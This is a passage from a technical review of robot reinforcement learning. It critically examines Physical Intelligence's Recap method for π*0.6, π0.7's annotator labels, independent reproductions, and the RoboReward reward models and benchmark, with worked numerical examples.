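Because the policy learns by imitation, the positive tag makes it reproduce the actions that passed the threshold, each as often as it occurs among the positive examples. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, and 25% of the grasps in the data use the handle. Of the handle grasps, 80% pass the threshold, and of the rim grasps, 20%. Handle grasps that pass then make up $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ of all the data, and rim grasps that pass make up $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. With the positive tag, the policy uses the handle in 0.20/0.35, or 57%, of its attempts.

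There are two ways to push this share higher. One is a stricter threshold. If only 40% of the handle grasps and 2% of the rim grasps pass, the share rises to 87%. The other is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. An image model that has learned to draw both with and without a caption can compare its two predictions and exaggerate the difference, so that the picture fits the caption more closely. Recap can do the same with the tag. In terms of probabilities, the resulting policy is

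$$\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that the data represent, a mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot's policy, and $I$ stands for the positive tag. The fraction measures how much more common an action is among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the policy with the positive tag and nothing more. At $\beta = 2$ the robot in the example uses the handle 84% of the time.

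Recap builds on an earlier method, CFGRL, which fixed the threshold at zero and tuned $\beta$. Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold, because a high $\beta$ can push actions to the edge of what the network has learned and make the robot move too aggressively. They use $\beta = 1$ by default and values from 1.5 to 2.5 where they help.

Amin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a policy of this form has at least as high an average return as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if the probability of the positive tag rises with the true advantage. A trained network only approximates that advantage. The return is also computed from the success labels, so the result holds equally well for labels that reward dropping the bowl behind the rim. Neither the threshold nor $\beta$ helps with an action missing from the data. If the robot has never grasped the cup from below, no tag will make it do so,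 except by accident. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Recap depends on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

### Why policy gradients fit flow matching poorly

π\*0.6 produces its movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a chunk of robot commands. This is a good way to represent several different movements that would all work, but there is no convenient formula for the probability of the chunk that comes out. Policy gradients, including PPO and GRPO, need this probability, which is why SimpleVLA-RL uses a policy that outputs tokens.

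Flow-matching training doesn't require the probability. For a recorded chunk $a$, the computer draws random noise $\omega$, mixes the two, and trains the network $f_\theta$ to recover the difference between them. The loss is

$$\big\lVert\, \omega - a - f_\theta\big(\eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega,\; I, o, \ell\big) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture is the recorded action. (The network also learns to predict a version of the same chunk in tokens, with the usual loss for language models.) The tag $I$ is just another input. A developer who can train a flow-matching policy by imitation can therefore use Recap with few changes.

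For comparison, Amin and colleagues built a version of PPO for this model. They replaced the missing probability with a bound computed from the loss of a single refinement step. With this bound, PPO's usual clipping didn't reliably keep the new policy close to the old one, so they switched to a different constraint and set it very tightly. They suspect that old data was part of the problem. PPO works best with fresh rollouts every few updates, and a handful of real robots can't supply them as quickly as a simulator can.

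Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is an easier alternative. It is also a form of imitation, but it weights each example's loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the advantage. If an advantage of 20 steps multiplies the weight by $e^2$, an action at +20 gets a weight of about 7.4 and one at −20 gets about 0.14, so the first counts roughly 55 times as much. Amin and colleagues object that this discards much of the data. In Recap, both examples keep their full weight and differ only in the tag. Both alternatives did worse than Recap on the one task where Amin and colleagues compared them.

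### From pre-training to deployment and back

The training proceeds as follows:

1. Train a general value function and then a general policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, from many tasks and robots. The value function supplies the tags for the policy.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, with every tag set to positive. This is plain imitation learning, and it produces the starting policy.
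3. Let the robot attempt the task. Some rollouts run without interference, and in others an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People label each rollout as a success or a failure.
4. Fine-tune the general value function on all the data for this task so far, including the demonstrations.
5. Compute new tags with this value function and fine-tune the general policy on the same data. Return to step 3 if the result isn't good enough.

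The preprint and conference versions of the paper summarize step 2 differently. In the preprint's summary of the algorithm, a value function trained on the demonstrations supplies the tags at this step. But the preprint's text states that all tags are positive, which Amin and colleagues found slightly better. The conference version's summary matches that text.

In steps 4 and 5, Amin and colleagues restart training from the general networks of step 1, instead of continuing from the previous iteration, to avoid drift over several iterations. Restarting also helps when a label turns out to be wrong. With a policy gradient, an update based on a false positive stays in the weights even if somebody notices the error later, whereas in Recap, correcting the label in the dataset removes the error's direct influence the next time training restarts.

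The tags on old data can also change between iterations. An action that was faster than expected in the first round may be average in the second, once the value function has been trained on better rollouts, and its tag can then switch from positive to negative. Recap can likewise tag a slow stretch of a teleoperated demonstration as negative after the first round.

The amount of data per task is moderate. The table shows the rollouts that the team collected for four tasks.

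| Task | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts (per iteration) | 300 | 0 |
| Fold diverse laundry (total) | 450 | 287 |
| Make espresso (one iteration) | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble boxes (per iteration) | 600 | 360 |

Operators gave no corrections for T-shirt folding, partly because the policy worked almost as fast as they did, which made it hard for them to step in. One round of fine-tuning took about 200 GPU-hours on average, ranging from 20 to 520. The value function adds 5 to 10% to pre-training time. It doesn't slow the deployed policy, which runs with a fixed positive tag and never uses the value function.

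### Where the designers' choices enter

Recap uses the same reward formula for espresso and for laundry, but people still make several decisions that determine what the policy learns:

| Choice | Setting in Recap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | A person's verdict on each rollout | Determines which rollouts receive the failure penalty |
| Price of time | 1 per step | Makes a quick success better than a slow one |
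| $C_{\text{fail}}$ | A large constant | Determines how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a failure |
| Threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ | About 40% of rollout data positive, or 10% for T-shirts and shorts | Determines how selective the positive tag is |
| Human corrections | Always positive | Overrides the value function's estimate |

For the success rates that Amin and colleagues report, human raters assess each rollout by task-specific criteria, such as the quality of the fold or damage to the box, and the team combines these assessments into a single label of success or failure. An espresso attempt counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds).

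Among rollouts labelled successful, the return depends only on duration. If a neat fold takes three seconds longer than a sloppy one and raters accept both, the neat fold's return is 150 lower. Recap will therefore favour the sloppiest fold that raters accept, if sloppiness saves time. Likewise, slamming the portafilter into the machine doesn't lower the return unless a rater counts it as a mistake. The time penalty makes the policy faster, but it can also worsen qualities that the criteria leave out.

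$C_{\text{fail}}$ sets the exchange rate between speed and reliability. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, its average return is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[T] - (1-p)\,C_{\text{fail}}$$

With $C_{\text{fail}} = 10{,}000$, one percentage point of reliability is worth 100 steps, or two seconds, per attempt. That might suit a café, but a laboratory handling dangerous liquids would want a far higher penalty. The policy follows this trade-off only roughly, because the tag doesn't record the size of the advantage. An action that saves half a second and one that prevents a spill can both get the same positive tag.

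The designers can also adjust this balance by moving the threshold, which changes what the policy learns from the same rollouts and success labels. An action with a value of +20 might pass a threshold that lets through 40% of the data but fail one that lets through 10%. For T-shirts and shorts, imitation had produced a reliable but slow policy, so Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive and the tag picked out the most efficient movements.

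Recap gives every human correction the positive tag without calculating its advantage. The preprint justifies this by assuming that experts always provide good corrective actions. In the conference version, Amin and colleagues compare the rule to DAgger, which also treats a person's interventions as correct. They acknowledge more openly that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over in the middle of a movement is disruptive. If an operator takes over and spends a second getting their bearings, the advantage would be about −50. The example still gets the positive tag, so the policy may learn to hesitate in the same situation. Amin and colleagues therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and leave finer points such as speed to the autonomous rollouts.

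Corrections can also distort the value function. If the robot tilts a cup dangerously, an operator takes over, and the rollout is labeled a success, the value targets before the takeover contain no failure penalty. The value function then learns to predict that tilted cups usually lead to success, even though the rollout succeeded only because the operator intervened. Luo and colleagues warn of a similar effect in HIL-SERL.

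In the conference version, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold, the division into bins and the rule for corrections are practical choices that worked well but may not be the best ones. They call for more systematic tests of how much each one matters.

### π0.7: scores from annotators instead of a value function

π0.7, the company's later model, also has labels in its prompt that describe how well the robot did, but they don't come from a trained value function. Besides the annotators' quality scores (from 1 to 5) and mistake marks, Ai and colleagues use a speed label, which is the length of the episode rounded to the nearest 500 steps. As in Recap, training sometimes leaves the labels out, all of them in 15% of examples and each one separately in a further 5%. At run time, the prompt asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed at the 15th percentile of episode lengths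 for the task, which means faster than about 85% of the recorded episodes. Ai and colleagues also apply classifier-free guidance to these labels, with weights from 1.3 to 2.2.

Physical Intelligence says the labels make it possible to train on robot recordings that might otherwise teach the model poor actions. An experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts supports this. Ai and colleagues ranked the human demonstrations by speed and quality of the fold, and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. With the labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew and its average quality fell, whereas without them the additional data could make the model worse. However, the models without labels lacked all three kinds, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the human scores from that of the speed label, and some of the benefit may come from the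 recording's length alone.

In Recap, a person labels each rollout a success or failure, and the value function is used to identify which seconds were good or bad. In π0.7, annotators do more of this themselves. Suppose a robot drops a cup, picks it up smoothly and finishes the task. Recap would probably label the drop negative and the recovery positive, because the value falls and then rises. An annotator would mark the drop as a mistake and perhaps give the whole episode a quality score of 3. The smooth recovery would then also be labeled 3, although prompting the policy for quality 5 might be more useful if it also produced good recoveries.

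An annotator's score also keeps the same meaning as the policies improve, whereas Recap's tag marks actions that are better than expected given the current data, a standard that rises with each iteration. π0.7 has no penalty for failure or for time taken, and no loop that keeps searching for a higher return. If annotators give high scores to folds that only look neat, the model will learn to copy those folds, but training won't search for new ways to fool the annotators.

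π0.7 nevertheless depends on Recap's value function indirectly. Ai and colleagues describe its training on rollouts from π\*0.6's reinforcement learning as a kind of distillation, in which one general model takes over the skills of several specialists. When they left out all rollouts collected by earlier policies, π0.7 did worse on every one of the π\*0.6 tasks that they tested. Human annotations replaced the value function in the prompt, but some of the best behaviour they describe came from policies that a value function had helped to train.

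## What the π*0.6 experiments found

Amin and colleagues used a two-armed robot to test Recap on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Each task has a written success criterion and a time limit.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Take one item from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in the top right corner of the table | 200 s |
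| Diverse laundry | Fold the item correctly and put it on a stack | 500 s |
| Espresso | Make and serve a double shot without a critical mistake | 200 s |
| Boxes | Turn a flat sheet of cardboard into a labelled box and stack it in a crate | 600 s |
| One T-shirt, strict rule | Fold the shirt correctly, with the collar facing up | 200 s |

The diverse-laundry policy was trained on 11 kinds of clothing. To limit variation in the measurements, Amin and colleagues scored it on only one kind, button-up shirts, which are among the hardest items.

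Because of the time limits, the success rate partly measures speed. A perfectly assembled box counts as a failure if it took 610 seconds, and most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The preprint doesn't give the rule for combining the raters' quality judgments into one success label, and that rule can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose the robot passes each of five checks 98% of the time, independently. The success rate is 90% if a rollout must pass all five checks and 99.6% if four are enough.

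### Throughput and success rates

Besides the success rate, Amin and colleagues report throughput, the number of successes per hour. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and an attempt lasts $\bar T$ seconds on average, counting failures, then

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{3600\,p}{\bar T}$$

The experiments compared the final policy with π0.6, which learned only by imitation, and with two earlier stages of π\*0.6. One had only been pre-trained with advantage tags. The other had also been fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, so comparing it with the final policy shows what practice on the robot added. The final policy did better than all three on every task.

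| Task | Final success rate | Change in throughput from practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Above 90% | About 50% higher after two rounds |
| Diverse laundry (button-up shirt) | Below the 90% range | More than doubled |
| Espresso | Above 90% | More than doubled |
| Boxes | About 90% for folding and for labelling | About doubled after two rounds |

The two versions of the paper plot these results with standard errors, but the text mostly gives ratios and ranges. A success rate of 90% over 300 rollouts, for example, has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. At that sample size, a difference of two or three points in success rate could be noise, but a doubling of throughput is far too large to be.

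For diverse laundry and espresso, the paper also reports that practice cut the failure rate by about half. In the company's announcement, Amin and colleagues make a stronger claim for espresso, that practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput. The claims about success and failure rates are hard to reconcile. If the final success rate is 90%, the policy started at about 80% if practice halved the failures, but below 45% if it more than doubled the successes. The paper's claim is more cautious and appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

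By the paper's account, most of the gain in espresso throughput must come from speed. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% increases throughput by only 12.5%, so doubling throughput would also require the average attempt to become about 44% shorter. One would expect this from a reward with a penalty for every step.

The paper also reports long runs in which the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. According to the announcement, the robot folded 50 laundry items and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used to package chocolates. The announcement also puts the espresso run at 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which is 18 hours rather than 13. Neither source gives success rates for these runs, but the boxes are useful evidence because they had to hold chocolates as well as satisfy a rater.

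### Two rounds of practice

For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of practice on four robots, without human corrections. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the policy faster. So the success labels and the time penalty were enough to improve this policy without an operator showing it anything new.

The box task used more data, with 960 rollouts per round instead of 300, some with corrections. The success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell in the first before rising sharply in the second.

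A policy can succeed more often yet complete fewer tasks per hour. For example, if its success rate rises from 60% to 70% but the average attempt lengthens from 300 to 400 seconds, throughput drops from 7.2 to 6.3 boxes per hour. Amin and colleagues' only explanation for the dip they observed is that long tasks need more data. The human corrections may have contributed, because even slow ones get the positive tag, but they didn't test this.

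The overall gain in throughput depends on the baseline. The preprint reports that throughput doubled *after* the second round, while the conference version reports that it doubled *during* that round. If throughput had fallen by 20% before the second round, doubling during that round would leave it only 60% above its original level.

### Recap against other ways of using the same data

To separate the effect of the advantage tags from that of having more data, Amin and colleagues trained AWR and PPO on the same data as the final Recap policy for the T-shirts and shorts task. They point out that this slightly favours AWR and PPO, because some of the data came from policies that Recap had already improved. Even so, neither improved much on the policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower, and PPO learned little under its tight constraint.

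However, AWR and PPO started from the ordinary π0.6, whereas Recap started from a model that had already learned to use advantage tags in pre-training, so some of the gap could come from that pre-training. The result is also weak evidence of how PPO would perform with a simulator supplying fresh rollouts.

The conference version adds a policy trained without the autonomous rollouts, which did worse than full Recap on the same task. Amin and colleagues describe this policy's data as demonstrations and corrections, but also report collecting no corrections for T-shirts and shorts in the two-round experiment. Removing the rollouts also removes their tags, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the tags. A cleaner test would train a policy on all the same data without the tags, but neither version reports one.

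### The collar experiment

In the last experiment, the robot folds a single orange T-shirt. The shirt always starts flat on the table, in a position from which the fine-tuned policy often folds it wrongly. A fold counts as a success only if the collar is centred and faces up. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that designers can change a particular behaviour by changing what counts as success. The raters only had to judge the finished fold, and the value function learned which earlier moments tended to lead to a rejected one, so nobody had to write code to find the collar or work out which movement turned the shirt the wrong way.

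The raters' criterion can make a large difference to the returns. Suppose the robot needs 100 seconds for a fold with the collar down and 104 seconds for one with the collar up, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 10,000:

| | Return if either fold counts | Return if the collar must face up |
|---|---|---|
| Collar down, 100 s | −5,000 | −15,000 |
| Collar up, 104 s | −5,200 | −5,200 |

If raters accepted both folds, Recap would not train the policy to avoid the collar-down fold, and in this example would slightly favour it because it is quicker. The policy would probably keep producing both, and its measured success rate would still look good. The strict rule turns the collar-up fold's small disadvantage into an advantage of 9,800 steps.

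The strict rule could work on its own only because the starting policy, though it often failed, already folded correctly in some rollouts.

It is also unclear whether the robot learned without human help. In the preprint's main text, Amin and colleagues write that this experiment used no corrections or additional demonstrations, and the conference version describes the data as entirely autonomous. But the preprint's appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes for it. If the appendix is right, operators may have shown the robot hundreds of times how to turn the collar up, and the 97% would result from both a stricter criterion and new human examples.

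The experiment also lacks a comparison policy trained with a looser criterion. The team could train one with little extra work by having raters relabel the same 600 first-round recordings, this time accepting the collar facing either up or down. If that policy still left the collar facing down, the stricter criterion would be responsible for the difference. If it also improved, extra practice with this shirt would explain part of the result.

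Although the new criterion was one sentence long, applying it took 1,200 judgments from raters and up to 67 hours of robot time, not counting resets. The result covers only one shirt in one starting position. A designer who wanted the collar up on every shirt would need to test other shirts and check that the robot hadn't become worse at something the raters weren't asked to judge.

### The same label for training and testing

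Physical Intelligence trained the policies, ran the tests and supplied the success labels. The preprint does not report whether raters knew which policy they were watching, or how often two raters agreed. These omissions matter more for judging the quality of a fold than for judging whether coffee was spilled, because a rater who expects the newer policy to do better might grade its folds more leniently.

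A more basic problem is that success labels determine both the reward and the reported success rate. In the T-shirts and shorts experiment, the rollouts that measured one policy also became training data for the next. This uses robot time efficiently, and it doesn't mean that a policy was tested on its own training data. But if raters regularly accept folds that fall open when someone picks up the garment, training can make such folds more common while the reported success rate rises.

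Amin and colleagues don't test for label noise or reward hacking. To measure the effect of noise, they could flip 5% or 10% of the labels at random and train again. Reward hacking requires a different test, because the errors would cluster in whatever the policy had learned to exploit. They could inspect the accepted rollouts from each round more closely, for example by lifting the folded shirts or pressing on the box flaps. If a growing share failed this inspection each round, the policy would be learning to satisfy the raters rather than to do the task. The paper reports no such case, but with only one or two rounds of practice, reward hacking had little opportunity to develop.

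The tests also took place in the same settings as the practice, according to the conference version. They show that a robot can get better at using the espresso machine it practiced on, but not that it would do as well with another.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People still have to label the rollouts, reset the scene and step in with corrections. Exploration is mostly greedy, so the robot mainly tries actions its policy already rates highly. Training happens in batches instead of continuously. They suggest that a VLA policy could eventually reset its own scene, but people would still have to judge whether each rollout succeeded.

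### Reproductions outside Physical Intelligence

A small student project ran the comparison missing from the paper. It used an openly available policy for a simulated humanoid robot that has to bend down and pick up an object. The students collected 500 rollouts, of which 36% succeeded, trained a value function on them and tagged the best 30% of the data as high-advantage. They then trained one policy with the tags and another on the same rollouts without them, and tested each in 500 attempts:

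| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained with tags, prompted for high advantage | 30.8% |
| Trained with tags, prompted for low advantage | 21.5% |
| Trained on the same rollouts without tags | 18.2% |

The first two rows use the same network with a different word in its prompt, so the difference in their results shows that the policy learned to respond to the tag. The improvement over untagged imitation is 12.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 17.9).

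The tags helped even though the value function was mediocre. Its AUC was 0.703, so from the opening moments of one successful and one failed rollout, it scored the successful one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the best policy in the table did worse than the policy that collected the rollouts, which succeeded 36% of the time. The students left the original demonstrations out of the second stage to keep the comparison clean, whereas Recap keeps them in. Their results support using advantage tags to learn from mixed data, but don't reproduce Recap's improvement from practice. The project also covered only one task, with one training run and one round, and its success labels came from a simulator instead of human raters.

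Another reproduction, OpenTau's *RECAP Training on pi0 policy*, is a tutorial for open-source training software that applies the method to π0 in LIBERO. It starts from a policy with an 80% success rate on a task with a moka pot and collects about 300 rollouts per round, but it gives no success rate after training with Recap. Unlike the paper, it gives a value for the failure penalty, setting $C_{\text{fail}}$ to 1,000 steps. It scales returns by 1,600, which leaves room for episodes of up to 600 steps, so even the slowest success has a higher return than the quickest failure.

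*RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with Recap on a real robot, using π0.5 as the policy. Physical Intelligence's code wasn't available, so the comparison used a reproduction of Recap from the open-source project RLinf. RePO-VLA learns from recovery data, which people record by deliberately causing slips and displacing objects, then correcting the errors. Both methods had the same number of training steps and the same budget of recovery data, and the evaluation was blind. However, the test left out Recap's repeated rounds of practice, and the data used for Recap contained fewer severe failures. *RePO-VLA* therefore presents the results as complementary, not as evidence that either method is better overall.

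Newer evidence from Physical Intelligence's customers is weaker still. In a testimonial the company published, a partner that packs online orders describes clear gains in throughput and reliability from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. But the partner gives no figures and refers to π0.6 rather than π*0.6, the version trained with Recap.

The largest related experiment is in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used up to 96 real robots and included an adapted version of Recap among its baselines. Like Recap, its method starts from one human success label per rollout, but it has no value function. When a rollout fails, a program takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the successful rollouts for similar moments. Those successful segments then appear more often in the imitation training of the policy, a version of π0. On a phone-packaging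 task, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The test consisted of 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, which is stricter than testing in the same setting used for training.

This method could be unusually sensitive to false positives. If an operator accepts a phone that is badly seated in its box, that rollout is counted as a success. Later failures of the same kind will look very much like that rollout, so the search is likely to select it, and the policy will imitate the mistake more often than if the program had chosen successes at random. *Learning from Fleet Experience* removes the need for new demonstrations and corrections once practice begins, but operators still reset the scenes and judge every rollout on all 96 robots.

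## RoboReward: one reward model for many robots and tasks

A reward model that could score any robot on any task would replace the per-task classifiers in HIL-SERL and ConRFT and the person who labels every rollout in Recap. Such a model has to learn what failure looks like, but public robot datasets contain few failures because researchers mostly collect them for imitation learning and keep the attempts that worked. Open X-Embodiment, for example, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. A network trained only on those demonstrations could match every training label by predicting success for every video.

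In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turn videos of successful robot attempts into examples of failure. They use these examples to train two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that score a video of a whole rollout from 1 to 5. Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, measures how well these and other VLMs score robot videos.

### Making failures out of successes

The score depends on the final state of the scene:

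| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, but one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

One way to make a failure is to keep the video and change the instruction. In an example from the paper, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video shows partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction is to clean the pot, it shows no success at all. For a demonstration that ends with a bowl in the middle of a plate, a full set of instructions might be:

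| Instruction paired with the video | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the plate | 5 | This is the original task |
| Put the bowl on the left edge of the plate | 4 | The bowl is on the right plate but slightly out of position |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 3 | The robot moved the right object to the wrong place |
| Put the bowl in the drawer and close it | 2 | The robot moved the bowl but never opened the drawer |
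| Open the drawer | 1 | The drawer hasn't moved |

Lee and colleagues automated this with two existing models. GPT-5 mini, a VLM from OpenAI, processes one frame per second, describes the scene and plans a failure for each score. A small language model, Qwen3, writes the instructions. GPT-5 mini then checks whether each score fits the video, and the program tries again if the set is inconsistent. VLAC's developers also paired videos with wrong instructions, but labelled all of these pairs as no progress. RoboReward's graded scores require a model to judge how much of the instruction the robot carried out.

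The other way to make a failure is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. Suppose the bowl demonstration lasts eight seconds. If the video is cut at two seconds, the arm is still approaching the bowl, which would score 1. At four seconds the gripper has lifted the bowl just off the table, which might score 2, and at six it holds the bowl over the plate, which might score 3. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too, because a video cut after the robot has put the bowl down would still show a success.

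Neither method can turn the bowl demonstration into a video that shows the bowl behind the plate's rim, and the same limit applies to VLAC's reversed recordings. An instruction such as "put the bowl behind the plate" can teach the model that the two places differ, but the images paired with it only show the bowl on the plate. The prompts also instruct GPT-5 mini not to base near misses on releasing the gripper, and they list holding or releasing it among the details that may count as minor. A robot that pressed the bowl onto the plate and never let go might therefore still score 4.

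Lee and colleagues get examples of real failures from RoboArena, where people compare policies on real robots and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. They convert these ratings to the five-point scale. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about 16%.

### Why RoboReward predicts progress

Lee and colleagues chose the five-point score after a study on three simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg). They trained a VLM to predict one of three rewards from the video of an episode: a success label, a continuous progress value from 0 to 1, or the same progress value in five levels. The simulator provided the correct answers. They then used each learned reward to train a policy with DSRL, the method from the RARM experiments that learns which random noise to feed a policy.

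Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success label, while the learned success label did much worse. The simulator's label is also a single bit, so the problem was the learned label's errors, which were too frequent or more harmful, rather than its format. One possible reason is that a wrong bit grants or removes the whole reward, whereas a model that outputs 4 instead of 5 still gives most of it. The two progress rewards performed about equally, and Lee and colleagues chose the one with five levels because people can label it more consistently.

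They also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Their measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i - r_i\rvert$$

If a model gives three rollouts scores of 5, 4 and 2 when the correct scores are 5, 5 and 1, its error is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

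Lee and colleagues measured this error for an untrained VLM and for several checkpoints of the reward model saved at different points in its training. They then used each one to train policies on all three tasks. Accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with the policy's success rate (r = 0.83) and accounted for about 69% of its variation.

The text mentions only "multiple" checkpoints, so it is hard to judge how precise the correlation is. An untrained VLM and half-trained checkpoints are probably much less accurate than the finished model, and a few very poor reward models can produce a high correlation by themselves. The study is good evidence that a bad reward model trains a bad policy, but weaker evidence that the slightly more accurate of two good reward models will train the better policy.

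### How 22 models scored robot videos

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that do not appear in the training data. A person checked each example and discarded it if the video didn't justify the score. Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs, including their own two. The table shows some of the results.

| Rank | Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
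|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always output 3 would have an error of 1.2. The bottom four models had larger errors. RoboReward 8B started from Qwen3-VL 8B, so the additional training reduced the error by about a quarter.

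The overall error averages 23 subsets with equal weight, so the 1,000 episodes in RoboArena count as much as the 19 in another subset. If every episode counted equally, the error would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, a wider gap than in the table.

GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, because it helped write and check the made-up failures in the test set. Human annotators saw its reasoning when they decided whether to keep an example. On RoboArena, where people set the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

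No model did well on every subset. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on a subset of household tasks such as setting the table, but 1.37 on one where two arms handle a towel. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.20 on the household tasks and 1.39 on the towel tasks. Before the RoboReward training, the same network had errors of 0.70 and 1.09 on the household and towel tasks, so the training made it worse at both. Both subsets had fewer than 170 training examples, but so did two others on which RoboReward 8B did well.

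Average error also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. A model that is off by one point on 60% of episodes has an average error of 0.6, and so does a model that gives a 5 to complete failures in 15% of episodes and scores the rest correctly. The second model would be much more dangerous as a reward, because those failures would earn as much as real successes.

Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the training data for the 4-billion-parameter model to see which ones mattered:

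| Training data | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboReward concludes that real failures from a single type of robot are not enough to train a general reward model. But adding synthetic failures to the training data made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only subset with real failures. The other subsets contain only demonstrations and synthetic failures, so nearly all of the improvement is on examples produced by the same procedure as the training data. The comparison doesn't show whether synthetic failures help a model recognise real ones on other robots.

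### Practice on a real arm

A real-robot experiment gives some evidence on this, because the failures came from a robot practising two tasks that were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues used a WidowX, a small robot arm, to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel or pull out a drawer. The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. It received an image of the goal instead of an instruction, so it wasn't a VLA policy.

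They improved this policy with DSRL and compared three rewards, each given at the end of an episode. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, each gave a score from 1 to 5. Practice lasted 6,000 steps per task and reward, or at least 86 episodes, since an episode could last up to 70 steps. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

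| Reward during practice | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks. It led to 10 successes in 20 trials (50%), compared with 15 in 20 (75%) for the human verdict, but that gap could be due to chance. The gap between 10 successes with RoboReward and 2 with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

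Lee and colleagues give three examples of Gemini's mistakes. Gemini gave a 5 to a rollout in which the drawer stayed shut, a 2 to one in which the robot opened it, and a 5 to one that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel. Its description of the first video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which hadn't happened. The model recognised the objects and what the robot was trying to do, but made up the outcome.

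The RoboReward paper also points out that the reward model that was more accurate on RoboRewardBench trained the better policies. With only two reward models, the two rankings had an even chance of matching by luck, so this adds little to the evidence from the simulated study.

### Robometer and RoboJev

Robometer, another general-purpose reward model, has 4 billion parameters and also starts from Qwen3-VL. According to *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it is trained both to predict progress at each frame and to tell which of two rollouts is better. The comparisons make failed rollouts easier to use, because labeling them only requires judging which attempt was worse, not how far each one got. The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains over a million trajectories, and Wan and colleagues describe its labels as partly human and partly automatic.

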